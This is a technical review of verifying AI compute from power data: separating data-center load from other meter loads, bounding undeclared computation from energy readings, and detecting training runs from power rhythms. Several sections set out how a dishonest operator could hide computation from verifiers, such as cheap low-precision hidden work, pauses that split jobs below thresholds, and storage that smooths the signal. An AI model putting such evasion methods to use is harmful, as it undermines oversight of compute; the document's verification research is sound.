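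Haddad and colleagues call industrial disaggregation "inherently unidentifiable", meaning that many combinations of loads produce the same total. Software can only choose the combination that best fits the information it already has about the machines.

The evidence is weaker for whole substations and regions. Koechlin, Bovera and colleagues found only two earlier attempts to break down electricity demand above the level of a building (*A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand*, 2025). Their method divides Italy's hourly demand among households, industry and services. It represents each day as a mixture of a few typical daily profiles and requires the mixtures to agree with each sector's known annual use and monthly trend. They fitted it to data from 2021 and 2022 and tested it on data from 2023.

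The monthly estimates had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with official indicators for the three sectors. A standard seasonal forecast that used no data from 2023 did about as well (0.96 to 0.97), so the grid readings added little to what the previous two years had already shown. Koechlin and colleagues had no hourly figures for each sector, so nobody has checked the hourly split. Industry was the easiest sector to separate because its daily profile is steady, so the method would probably classify a data center with a flat load as industry.

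### How fluctuations add up

Other loads on a meter make a data center's average power harder to estimate, but they interfere less with the once-a-second rhythm of training. The reason is how fluctuations add. If N machines rise and fall together, the total swing is N times the swing of one machine. If each fluctuates independently, some rise while others fall, and most of the movement cancels. In that case the variances add (the variance is the square of the typical fluctuation), so the total fluctuation grows only as the square root of N:

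synchronized machines: total swing = N × swing of one machine

independent machines: total fluctuation ≈ √N × fluctuation of one machine

In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a training run's power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. For a chip that draws 700 watts, that is a drop of 210 watts. If 10,000 of these chips work in step, their total power swings by 2.1 megawatts. If they fluctuate by the same amount independently, the fluctuations mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 21 kilowatts. Kimpson and colleagues expect the same cancelling among separate copies of an inference service and among the power controllers built into the chips. A town or a hall of cloud servers can therefore add tens of megawatts to a reading without hiding a large training run's rhythm.

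The square-root rule fails when a common cause makes many loads change together. For instance, a hot afternoon turns on thousands of air conditioners, although over hours rather than once a second. The power draw of a single large machine, such as an arc furnace in a steel mill, can also swing by many megawatts.

### Several tenants in one building

Tenants of a shared data center often have similar servers. If two tenants with identical equipment swapped workloads, the building's total load would stay the same, so no analysis of that total could detect the swap. A verifier could detect it with the landlord's submeters, where they exist. Submeters on the supply to each tenant's servers are preferable because they measure IT power, so the verifier doesn't have to divide the shared cooling among tenants.

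Dividing shared cooling power among tenants can introduce a noticeable error. Suppose one tenant's servers draw 12 megawatts, another's draw 8, and shared cooling and losses take 6. Splitting the 6 in proportion to IT power assigns 3.6 megawatts to the first tenant, for a total of 15.6. If that tenant's servers have efficient liquid cooling and account for only 2 of the 6 megawatts, the correct total is 14.

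Submeters can't separate customers' electricity use if the tenant is a cloud provider that rents the same servers to many customers, sometimes for only a few hours. The submeter records the provider's total, and assigning it to particular customers requires the provider's job records.

### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mines use chips that can do only one kind of calculation, so they can't train or run AI models. But their electricity use looks much like a data center's, since a mine draws nearly constant power day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an EIA count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Some mining companies now also host AI servers, which can put both kinds of load behind one meter.

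When a data center shares a meter with a cryptocurrency mine, a submeter on the mine's supply can separate the two loads. This is usually practical because mining machines tend to have their own buildings and transformers. Without a submeter, an analyst can estimate the data center's load from the shared meter's reading while the mine is shut down. Miners often switch off when electricity prices are high, and some grid operators pay them to do so. If the shared meter drops from 100 megawatts to 42 when the mine shuts down, the data center was drawing at most 42 megawatts at that time. The estimate is reliable only if other evidence, such as the mine's records or a thermal image, confirms that the mine stopped and the data center didn't. It also doesn't show how the data center's load changes before the next shutdown.

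### Gas turbines and other on-site generation

A generator behind the meter lowers the grid import by the amount it produces, so a busy data center with turbines can import as much power as an idle one without them. The import can even be zero, as it would have been at Colossus 2 in May 2026, when Cleanview reported that the site had no utility power.

It is unclear how common on-site generation is. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses a commercial inventory that lists on-site generation at 87 facilities and none at 12,401. Those figures presumably leave out ordinary backup generators, which nearly all large data centers have.

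Utilities have a similar problem with rooftop solar panels. *Clustering Interval Load with Weather to Create Scenarios of Behind-the-Meter Solar Penetration* (2024) uses data from the Oregon utility Portland General Electric, which include total solar generation for only 383 customers. The other solar customers' meters recorded only the difference between generation and use. *Season-Independent PV Disaggregation Using Multi-Scale Net Load Temporal Feature Extraction* (2025) describes estimating unmeasured generation from the weather, because solar output closely follows it. This doesn't work for gas turbines, which run whenever the operator chooses.

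A meter on each generator is the best remedy, and fuel records are the next best:

electricity generated = heat content of the fuel × generator efficiency

Suppose the turbines in the earlier example burned gas with a heat content of 1,400 megawatt-hours in a day. Small turbines typically turn 30–40% of the heat into electricity, so they generated 420 to 560 megawatt-hours, an average of 17.5 to 23.3 megawatts. If the other terms held steady all day, this narrows the estimate of the data center's average load from 60–110 megawatts to 77.5–83.3. Turbines are less efficient at partial load, so the analyst should use an efficiency that fits how the operator ran them. Gas meters may provide hourly or daily totals. Deliveries of diesel by truck are harder to use because the fuel may sit in a tank for months.

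Thermal images, which don't require the operator's help, can show which turbines are hot. If the site has two 25-megawatt turbines and only one is hot, their combined output is between 0 and 25 megawatts, and the data center's load is between 60 and 85 megawatts. But an image covers only a moment, while fuel records cover the whole period. The United States also has a public database of hourly output from utility-scale fossil-fuel generators, but it may omit generators that supply only their owner.

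### Batteries and power smoothing

Batteries change when a site takes energy from the grid, but they barely change how much it takes over a month. Suppose a 15-megawatt battery at an 80-megawatt data center stores 30 megawatt-hours, charges and discharges fully once a day, and loses 10% of the energy. The loss is 3 megawatt-hours a day, less than 0.2% of the 1,920 megawatt-hours the data center uses. In any given hour, though, the grid import can differ from the data center's load by 15 megawatts. A monthly bill is therefore a good measure of energy, but hourly readings of the grid import may give the wrong times for when the site was busy. Recording the battery's charging and discharging at the same intervals as the grid import solves this problem.

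Faster energy storage smooths power from one second to the next. Operators have good reason to install it, since a large training run's swings can disturb the grid. But once the swings are smoothed, a meter at the site's entrance may no longer show the rhythm that identifies training. Kimpson and colleagues propose a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still measurable. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage charges and discharges in the same rhythm to cancel the swings. If the storage is inside the server racks, the meter has to be closer to the chips, which requires more intrusive access.

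These remedies follow from how the equipment works, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested them on a real facility. Their simulations include partial smoothing, but not storage large enough to flatten the load completely. Anyone who installs a meter should therefore get a wiring diagram showing where all the storage is, including batteries in backup-power units.

### Other consumers that resemble a data center

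The remedies so far assume that the analyst knows where the data center is. An analyst searching utility records for an undeclared data center has to distinguish it from other customers with large, steady loads. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates how many such customers there are at three sizes.

| Steady load | Size in H100-equivalents | Data centers worldwide at or above this load | Other customers with similar loads |
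|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

The data center counts at 10 and 0.1 megawatts come from a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, so they predate most of the recent construction of AI data centers. The count at 10 megawatts was probably too low even then, because it missed many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for their own use. Its range is also only a 70% confidence interval. Pilz and Heim gave no figure for 1 megawatt, and *How to Catch a GPU* infers that range from the other two rows. The lower end of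 the inferred range should be 335, because there may be only that many data centers above 10 megawatts.

The number of candidates rises steeply as the load gets smaller. A utility could check every 10-megawatt customer in its area, but not every 100-kilowatt one. The search also relies on a load that hardly changes during the day, but some AI data centers have a daily cycle.

Combining power records with images shortens the list of possible data centers. A 10-megawatt AI data center fits into about 2,000 square meters and often has cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with cooling towers and a steady 10-megawatt load would therefore stand out. Images help much less at 1 megawatt, because data centers of that size tend to use air-cooled chillers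 like those at hospitals and hotels. For the remaining cases, the utility could check each customer's type of business, or an inspector could visit.

### Do AI model releases show up in regional grid data?

Golden and colleagues argue that the effects of AI training and use are visible in public grid data, without access to the data centers. If they are right, a verifier might be able to detect training runs from regional records alone.

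Golden and colleagues examined 35.6 million hourly readings from US fossil-fuel generators between 2021 and 2023. For each of 19 AI model releases, they compared generators within 20 miles of the releasing company's AI data centers with generators elsewhere. This method, difference-in-differences, attributes to AI any change near the data centers that didn't also happen elsewhere. Relative to the month before release, nearby generators produced an extra 6.33 megawatt-hours per hour two months before release, which they interpret as training, and an extra 5.20 two months after release, which they interpret as inference.

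These results are weak evidence of what any data center was doing. The readings come from power plants, but a data center's electricity can come from plants much farther away, and a nearby plant may generate more because another one has broken down. The reported effects are only 2–3% of an average generator's output of 218 megawatts. The study adjusts for weather and fuel prices, but many other things can change output by that amount.

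It is also uncertain when and where the models were trained. Golden and colleagues link each release to all of the company's AI data centers, whether or not those centers were used for that model, and they list confirmed training locations for only a few models. The release date is a poor guide to when training happened. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, so its main training run can't have caused extra generation two months before the release.

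The result for training has a more basic problem. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups of generators would have followed the same trend without the event, and researchers usually test this by checking whether their trends matched beforehand. A clear difference before the release would normally count against the method. Golden and colleagues treat that difference as evidence of training, but they also support their assumption with a test that found no significant difference before the release (p = 0.32). Their evidence of training therefore depends on an early difference that, if real, would cast doubt on the assumption.

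The robustness checks add to the doubt. The average effect rises to 74 megawatt-hours per hour with only confirmed training locations, and is 63 with verified release dates. These figures are about 10 to 14 times the main estimates, yet Golden and colleagues describe this as attenuation, which means a weaker effect. They also repeated the analysis with random dates and random locations, and report a p-value of 1.00 in every case. Such p-values should normally be scattered between 0 and 1, so getting 1.00 every time suggests a fault in the test.

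Even a sound version of this study would give only an average over many generators and releases, and a verifier couldn't use that to determine what one site was running. Meter records from a site with known training dates would be a much better test. One candidate is the data center in West Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4. The local utility should have its interval readings.

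## How many operations a quantity of energy allows

After separating the computers' energy from everything else on the meter, an analyst still has to convert it into operations, and there is no fixed rate for doing so. One kilowatt-hour on an A100 allowed between about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in the cases that Kimpson and colleagues measured. An analyst can still use an energy reading to set an upper limit on how much undeclared work a machine could have done. But if the operator is trying to cheat, that limit is higher than the machine's whole capacity in the declared work's number format, even when the analyst knows that format and has a perfect meter.

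### What sets the energy per operation

Four factors determine how much energy an operation takes:

energy per operation ≈ number format × number values × data movement × voltage²

Clock speed isn't in the formula because a faster clock raises the power and the operation rate by the same proportion. It matters indirectly, since chips generally need a higher voltage to run at a faster clock.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three factors with 60 versions of one matrix multiplication, combining five number formats, six patterns of values, and two ways of supplying the data. The size of the matrices determines the exact number of operations (2n³ for two n-by-n matrices), so dividing the measured energy by that number gives the energy per operation. To isolate each factor, they held the other two fixed and compared the versions that used the least and the most energy per operation.

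The number format made the largest difference, the factor of 13.5 mentioned earlier. Circuit size explains only part of it, because the A100 also does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic much more slowly, at a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second compared with 312 trillion in 16-bit formats. Its idle power is spread over far fewer operations, so it accounts for at least 3 of the 19.5 picojoules per operation in the most energy-intensive case.

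The values changed the energy by a factor of 1.88 because they determine how many bits flip from one number to the next. No bits flip with zeros, about half flip with random numbers, and all flip with a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns. Random numbers took nearly as much energy as the checkerboard, so ordinary AI work is probably near the high end of this energy range. Data movement changed the energy by only 4% because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. It would matter much more in work that spends most of its time fetching data.

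Other measurements also indicate that the values being processed affect power use. When Gregersen, Patel and Choukse changed only the values in fixed-size matrices, an A100's power varied by up to 38% (*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, 2024). The trends were consistent on Nvidia's previous and next data center GPUs, the V100 and H100. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), an A100 drew 67% more power when multiplying random 64-bit numbers than when multiplying fixed ones. It was also about 4% slower, so each operation took about 1.74 times the energy.

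Input values can affect speed even more on newer chips. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, finished one kind of matrix multiplication in 39% less time when half of its input was zeros instead of random numbers. The test didn't record power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain, but the chip may have been at its power limit, where operations that use less energy allow a faster clock. If so, a power meter would show the same reading for both runs, although one performed 1.6 times as many operations per second.

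Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the clock on their machine, so they didn't measure the voltage factor. They assume it is about 1.5, since a chip's voltage can move by roughly 10% in either direction and (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² is about 1.5. On newer chips, operators can save substantial energy by slowing the clock. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) slowed the clocks of H100 and GB200 GPUs during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. The best setting used 28.2% less GPU energy for the same amount of training and was only 0.4% slower. Part of that saving came from GPUs that were waiting for others, so it doesn't only reflect a change in energy per operation. When the same GPUs alternated between generating answers and learning from them, and waited less, the savings were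 5% to 12%.

An operator can also compute the same result with different operations. In *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026), software on a GB200 replaced each 32-bit multiplication with several 16-bit ones and produced about 40% more results per joule. The number of operations depends on whether one counts the multiplications the program needed or those the chip performed. Kimpson and colleagues count those the chip performed, because each one uses energy.

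### Deriving the limit on undeclared work

Suppose an operator declares a number of operations and a verifier measures the machine's energy over the same period. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm by itself. The energy then has three parts:

measured energy = (declared operations × energy of each) + (undeclared operations × energy of each) + overhead energy

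The verifier knows the number of declared operations, but has only a range for the energy of each one and for the overhead. A reading is suspicious only if it is higher than honest work could explain, so the verifier has to accept anything up to the declared work at its most expensive plus the highest overhead. To hide as much as possible, an operator does the declared work at its cheapest, keeps the overhead at its lowest, and uses the energy this frees for the cheapest undeclared operations available:

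undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × declared range + overhead range) ÷ lowest undeclared energy

Here the declared range is the highest energy per declared operation minus the lowest, and the lowest undeclared energy is also per operation.

The machine must also have time for the hidden work. Let C be the number of operations it could do in the period at its peak rate in the declared format, and let h be the share of C that the declared work uses. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs faster, the format ratio gives how many times faster:

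undeclared operations ≤ (1 − h) × format ratio × C

β is the largest amount of undeclared work that satisfies both limits, divided by C. Dividing each limit by C gives

energy limit = h × declared range ÷ lowest undeclared energy + overhead range ÷ (lowest undeclared energy × peak rate)

time limit = (1 − h) × format ratio

with the overhead range now in watts. β is the smaller of the two at the value of h that helps the operator most.

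| Input for an A100 | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, 16-bit | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | Cheapest and most expensive 16-bit versions of the matrix multiplication |
| Lowest energy per undeclared operation | 0.51 picojoules | 8-bit zeros added to a fixed 16-bit job |
| Overhead range | 41.2 watts | Idle readings from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, widened by 5% at each end for meter error |
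| Peak rate, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second | Nvidia's specification |
| Format ratio | 2 | 8-bit peak divided by 16-bit peak |

The 0.51 picojoules is less than the 0.79 for 8-bit zeros in the earlier measurements because the 0.79 includes a share of the power the chip draws regardless of how many operations it runs. To measure only the energy that extra operations add, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed 16-bit job within a ten-second window, put increasing amounts of 8-bit work in the remaining time, and measured how much the total energy rose with each added operation. The result was 0.53 picojoules per operation, and 0.51 is the lower end of its statistical uncertainty.

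With these figures, β is highest when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. That work draws 287 watts at 2.19 picojoules per operation and 144 watts at 1.10, a difference of 143 watts. The overhead range adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the resulting 184 watts could power 361 trillion undeclared operations per second. If the chip ran at its 8-bit peak of 624 trillion operations per second for the other 58% of the time, it would average 362 trillion. Both limits are about 1.16 times the 16-bit peak, so β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the undeclared operations use the 8-bit format, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit format.

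| Declared use (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

A lightly used machine has little declared work that could account for the energy of hidden work, and a fully used machine has no time to run hidden work. Training tends to fall between these extremes, where work is easier to hide. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, training on large batches used 28–44% of the chips' peak rate, a range that includes the worst point in the table.

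### How realistic the bound is

The bound combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, but there may be no single job that achieves all three. A physical test on an A100 showed an ambiguity of at least 0.41, so the true worst case for that chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

Some of the gap comes from using Nvidia's published peak rates, which real programs don't reach. With the rates Kimpson and colleagues achieved, 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit, β would be 0.91. They don't rely on this lower figure because an operator with better software could get closer to the peaks.

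Newer chips may be harder to constrain. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports measured B200 speeds of 1,926 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, 3,851 trillion in 8-bit and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit. An operator who declared 16-bit work and hid 4-bit work would have a format ratio of 4. That ratio would raise β to 1.56 if every other figure were the same as for the A100. The B200's actual β could be higher or lower, because nobody has published the energy ranges needed to calculate it.

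### Lowering β with more information

A verifier can reduce β by narrowing the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues calculate a series of cases, each keeping the conditions of the one before.

| Condition added | Input that changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared work's number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work under the same operating conditions | Declared range falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
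| The hidden work resembles measured AI work | Lowest undeclared energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed loaded throughout | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

By re-running the declared work on its own hardware with the same numerical values, the verifier can measure how much energy that work uses. This prevents the operator from running low-energy work while the verifier allows for high-energy work. A small uncertainty remains because two chips never use exactly the same energy. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, a little more than those measurements suggest. If the verifier's chips came from another manufacturer and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

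The other condition for 0.34 is that the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, which no verifier can yet do. If the verifier doesn't know it, the operator could run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did, and β would stay at about 1. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the verifier would need proof that the operator hadn't altered the report. The site could lock its clocks, or an external sensor might read the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use. The verifier would also have to know how the work moved data through the chip's memory. Re-running the declared work therefore gives the verifier very little today beyond confirming the work's format.

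The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the hidden work rather than on the verifier's observations. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiply zeros, so they do no useful work. Kimpson and colleagues therefore converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. This added 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules per operation, depending on the layer's configuration, and the lower end of the uncertainty is 2.53.

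This figure is a weak basis for a general minimum. It is higher than the 2.19 picojoules of the most energy-intensive 16-bit matrix multiplication, although most of the layer's arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers. Much of the energy probably goes to steps other than the multiplications, and an operator with better software could reduce it. At 1 picojoule per hidden operation, β would be 0.18 instead of 0.071. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study, not as a limit for all useful work.

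The last reduction excludes the overhead of a chip that hasn't yet loaded any program, since a chip busy with declared work has already loaded one. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. A trusted measurement of the overhead could lower β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who assumes the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as someone secretly training an advanced model might. This assumption lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. It suits the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point format, but is doubtful for newer chips because Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit formats.

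At peak, 10,000 A100s could perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 371 days. If each chip had its own meter, the chips' individual limits would add up. With β at 1.16, the meters could no longer rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations after about 320 days. Reaching that point would take three years with β at 0.34 and about 17 years with β at 0.059.

### Estimates when the operator is honest

Energy readings are much more informative if nobody is trying to manipulate them. Two small experiments in 2026 estimated the number of operations in training jobs from power and other signals, without looking at the programs. One used a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. The other used two V100 GPUs connected by a fast link. In both, scripts imitated language model training by processing random data, and a software tool calculated the true number of operations from the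 matrix sizes.

Both experiments started from the same idea:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The experimenter fitted the unknown constants to calibration jobs and then tested the formula on other jobs. The Jetson test used 21 model configurations that kept the GPU active at least 80% of the time, all in a 32-bit format. Each of 200 trials used 14 configurations for calibration and seven for testing. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the trials at least one job was off by more than 10%.

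The V100 test used 88 configurations in a 16-bit format and ran each one ten times. The median error was 15.1% with readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs, and 12.9% with power alone, so the other two signals made the estimates slightly worse. A small neural network that used all the signals reduced the error to 10.4%.

The experimenter then tried to distort the V100 estimates. The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. Unusual batch sizes and numbers of attention heads (the parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another) caused the largest errors, while limiting the GPUs' power made little difference. The neural network was the most accurate method on jobs that hadn't been manipulated, but the most vulnerable to manipulation. Six-second pauses made the monitoring software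 count one job as four, which could keep each part below a reporting threshold.

These errors are far smaller than β would suggest because the experiments fixed most of the conditions that β treats as the operator's choice. Each used one type of hardware, one number format and similar jobs for calibration and testing. None of the attacks filled the matrices with values that take little energy to process, switched to a different format or ran a second job in secret. The errors also aren't directly comparable with β, because they are shares of a job's operations and β is a share of the machine's capacity. An error of around 10% is reasonable to expect from an honest operator whose hardware the verifier has calibrated, but it gives little indication of how much computation a dishonest operator could hide.

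The calibration wouldn't carry over to another generation of chips. At rated power and peak 16-bit speed, a V100 uses 2.4 picojoules per operation and an H100 uses 0.7. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how operators can estimate their own utilization without power readings, using the clock speed and an on-chip counter that records how busy the matrix-multiplication units are. But a verifier could rely on that counter only if the operator couldn't tamper with it.

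### From one chip to a data center

All the measured values of β come from one GPU model. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, not from an external meter. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so they used the 5% figure it gives for power readings on much older chips.

Placing the power meter farther from the chip adds more uncertainty. If a verifier knows only the facility's total power and that the PUE is between 1.2 and 1.3, the uncertainty in IT power is about 8%, or 33 watts for a chip that draws 400. Adding this to the overhead range would raise the lowest β from 0.059 to about 0.10, before counting the processors and network equipment that share the supply.

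More frequent readings don't help in this calculation, which uses only total energy. If the energy per operation and the overhead can change freely from one moment to the next, the shape of the power curve gives no further information about the total number of operations. Real chips can't change their power and clock speed so freely, so a verifier who modeled those restrictions could probably lower β somewhat, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

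Kimpson and colleagues don't give a version of the formula for a whole facility, partly because the operator decides which chips do the declared work. Suppose half of a site's A100s run declared work at full capacity and the other half are supposed to be idle. With a meter on every chip, the busy chips have no time for hidden work, and the idle chips have almost no declared work that could account for extra energy use. The formula then limits hidden work to 0.13 of the site's capacity. With a single meter for the whole site, the uncertainty about the busy chips' energy use could hide 8-bit work on the idle chips, and the limit would rise to 1.0.

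## Recognizing model training in facility power

An analyst can recognize a large training run by the regular rise and fall in the site's power, without knowing how much energy each operation takes. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can record this rhythm, which is lost in billing data. In simulations, a detector that tracks the rhythm as its speed changes found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real facility, and the few public measurements suggest that real rhythms are often slower than the simulated ones.

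### Where the iteration cadence comes from

Each repetition of the training cycle is called an iteration. At the end of each iteration, the chips exchange results so that they all start the next one with the same parameters. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that chips use much more power when calculating than when exchanging results, so power rises and falls once per iteration. The iteration cadence is the rate of these swings in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

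The rhythm of training iterations remains visible in the total power of thousands of chips because no chip can start the next iteration until the slowest one has finished. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on different numbers of servers and found that the typical fluctuation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, rather than to its square root, as it would if the servers fluctuated independently.

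Waiting for other chips also deepens the swings in power. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power of a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, by only a few watts out of about 370.

The cadence drifts because one slow component delays the whole run. Overheating chips, congested network links and overloaded processors can slow training by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day can alter the speed by another 1–2%. Small random differences between iterations also blur the cadence slightly but don't change its average.

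### The simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues had no fast power recordings from a real AI facility, so they tested their October 2026 detector on simulated ones. They started from a load model that Ko and Zhu had built to study grid stability (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025). In this model, a training run repeats a cycle at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. The chips calculate for 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% while they exchange results. The timing and power levels vary randomly from cycle to cycle.

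Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements of chips and reports of grid disturbances. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told them the resulting curves matched their experience. This feedback is useful support, but Ko and Zhu couldn't compare the curves numerically with a facility's meter readings because operators keep those private.

Kimpson and colleagues added slow drift, in which the cadence wanders from its starting value and tends to return over about 50 iterations. They also added a model of inference, which Ko and Zhu had left out. It consists of irregular fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with short pulses when new requests arrive. Kimpson and colleagues based the model on how serving software works, but haven't compared it with measured power. They chose the fluctuations' size themselves, and made them large so that a detector couldn't identify training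 just by its greater variability.

In the simulated site, one main job uses 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference. The small jobs run in both cases, so their weaker rhythms must not trigger it. The 90% share is Ko and Zhu's educated guess about future sites, and a data center with several equally large jobs could look quite different.

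### How the detector follows a moving rhythm

The detector works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the average power from a five-minute recording and cuts the rest into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of the fluctuations in each frame at each frequency. Placed side by side, the results form a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is over time. The detector uses 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide.
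2. It divides the strength in each bin by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called contrast, is 0 for a typical bin and 1 for a bin about 2.7 times as strong. This step prevents a general rise or fall in the fluctuations from looking like a rhythm.
3. It finds the best path through the map, choosing one bin in each frame. A path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin it moves up or down between frames.
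4. It reports training if the score of the best path is above a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that only 1% of the simulated recordings without a main training run exceed it.

The score in the third step is

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for moving lets a path follow a drifting cadence but lowers the score of a path that jumps between random peaks. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly by keeping only the best path to each bin in each frame. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

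The threshold is about 0.91. A path that never moves reaches that score if its bins are typically 2.5 times as strong as the median. Even pure noise contains some path stronger than average. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73.

Kimpson and colleagues tried six amounts of drift, with 200 recordings of each kind. The detector found every training run when the cadence typically strayed by up to 0.4 Hz from its baseline, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which checks for a strong peak at one fixed frequency, found 98% of runs without drift but only 59% at 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because a moving cadence spreads its power over many frequencies. A second fixed-frequency test, which requires the cycles to stay exactly regular throughout the recording, never found more than 3%.

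The detector is also close to the best possible for these simulations. Kimpson and colleagues compared it with a test that was given the average spectrum of each kind of simulated site, which a real verifier would not have. That test found every run, and the detector found at least 96% of them.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. With 200 recordings, a rate of 1% means two false alarms, so the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%. The measured rate also applies only if inference at a real site resembles the simulation.

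### What the meter must record

A meter needs about 3.4 readings a second, or two per cycle, to show every rhythm up to 1.7 Hz at its true frequency. In the simulations, two readings a second still detected nearly every training run, but one reading a second detected only 33%.

Two readings a second are enough because a rhythm too fast for the meter still shows up in the readings at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. A 1.2 Hz rhythm, for example, appears at 0.8 Hz, which is still in the range that the detector searches. This works only if the meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations before it takes a reading. A meter with a sharp filter needs the full 3.4 readings a second.

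Aliasing can also make other fluctuations look like training. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency mine in Texas whose power oscillated by 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz. A grid instrument that reported 30 times a second showed this as an oscillation of 25 megawatts at 7.5 Hz. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) recounts how the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in Virginia to a data center's backup-power units. A meter that took two brief, unfiltered readings a second would show that oscillation at 0.7 Hz, where the detector looks for training. A verifier who can choose the meter should therefore ask for a filter and at least ten readings a second.

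The meter must also not average for too long, because highs and lows in the same reading cancel. For a smooth swing,

share of the swing that remains = |sin(π × f × τ)| ÷ (π × f × τ)

where f is the cadence in hertz and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At a cadence of 0.9 Hz, averaging over half a second leaves 70% of the swing and averaging over one second leaves 11%. A 1 Hz swing would vanish completely in one-second averages, because each would cover exactly one cycle. In the simulations, with 20 readings a second, the detector found 94% of runs with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging.

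Billing meters usually average over 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. The sine is never more than 1, so the share that remains at 0.9 Hz is at most

1 ÷ (π × 0.9 × 900) = 0.00039

A reading changes by less than 0.04% of the swing's size, so a swing of 10 megawatts would change it by less than 4 kilowatts. Billing data has only one reading every 15 minutes, so no software could use even that small change to recover how fast the power rises and falls.

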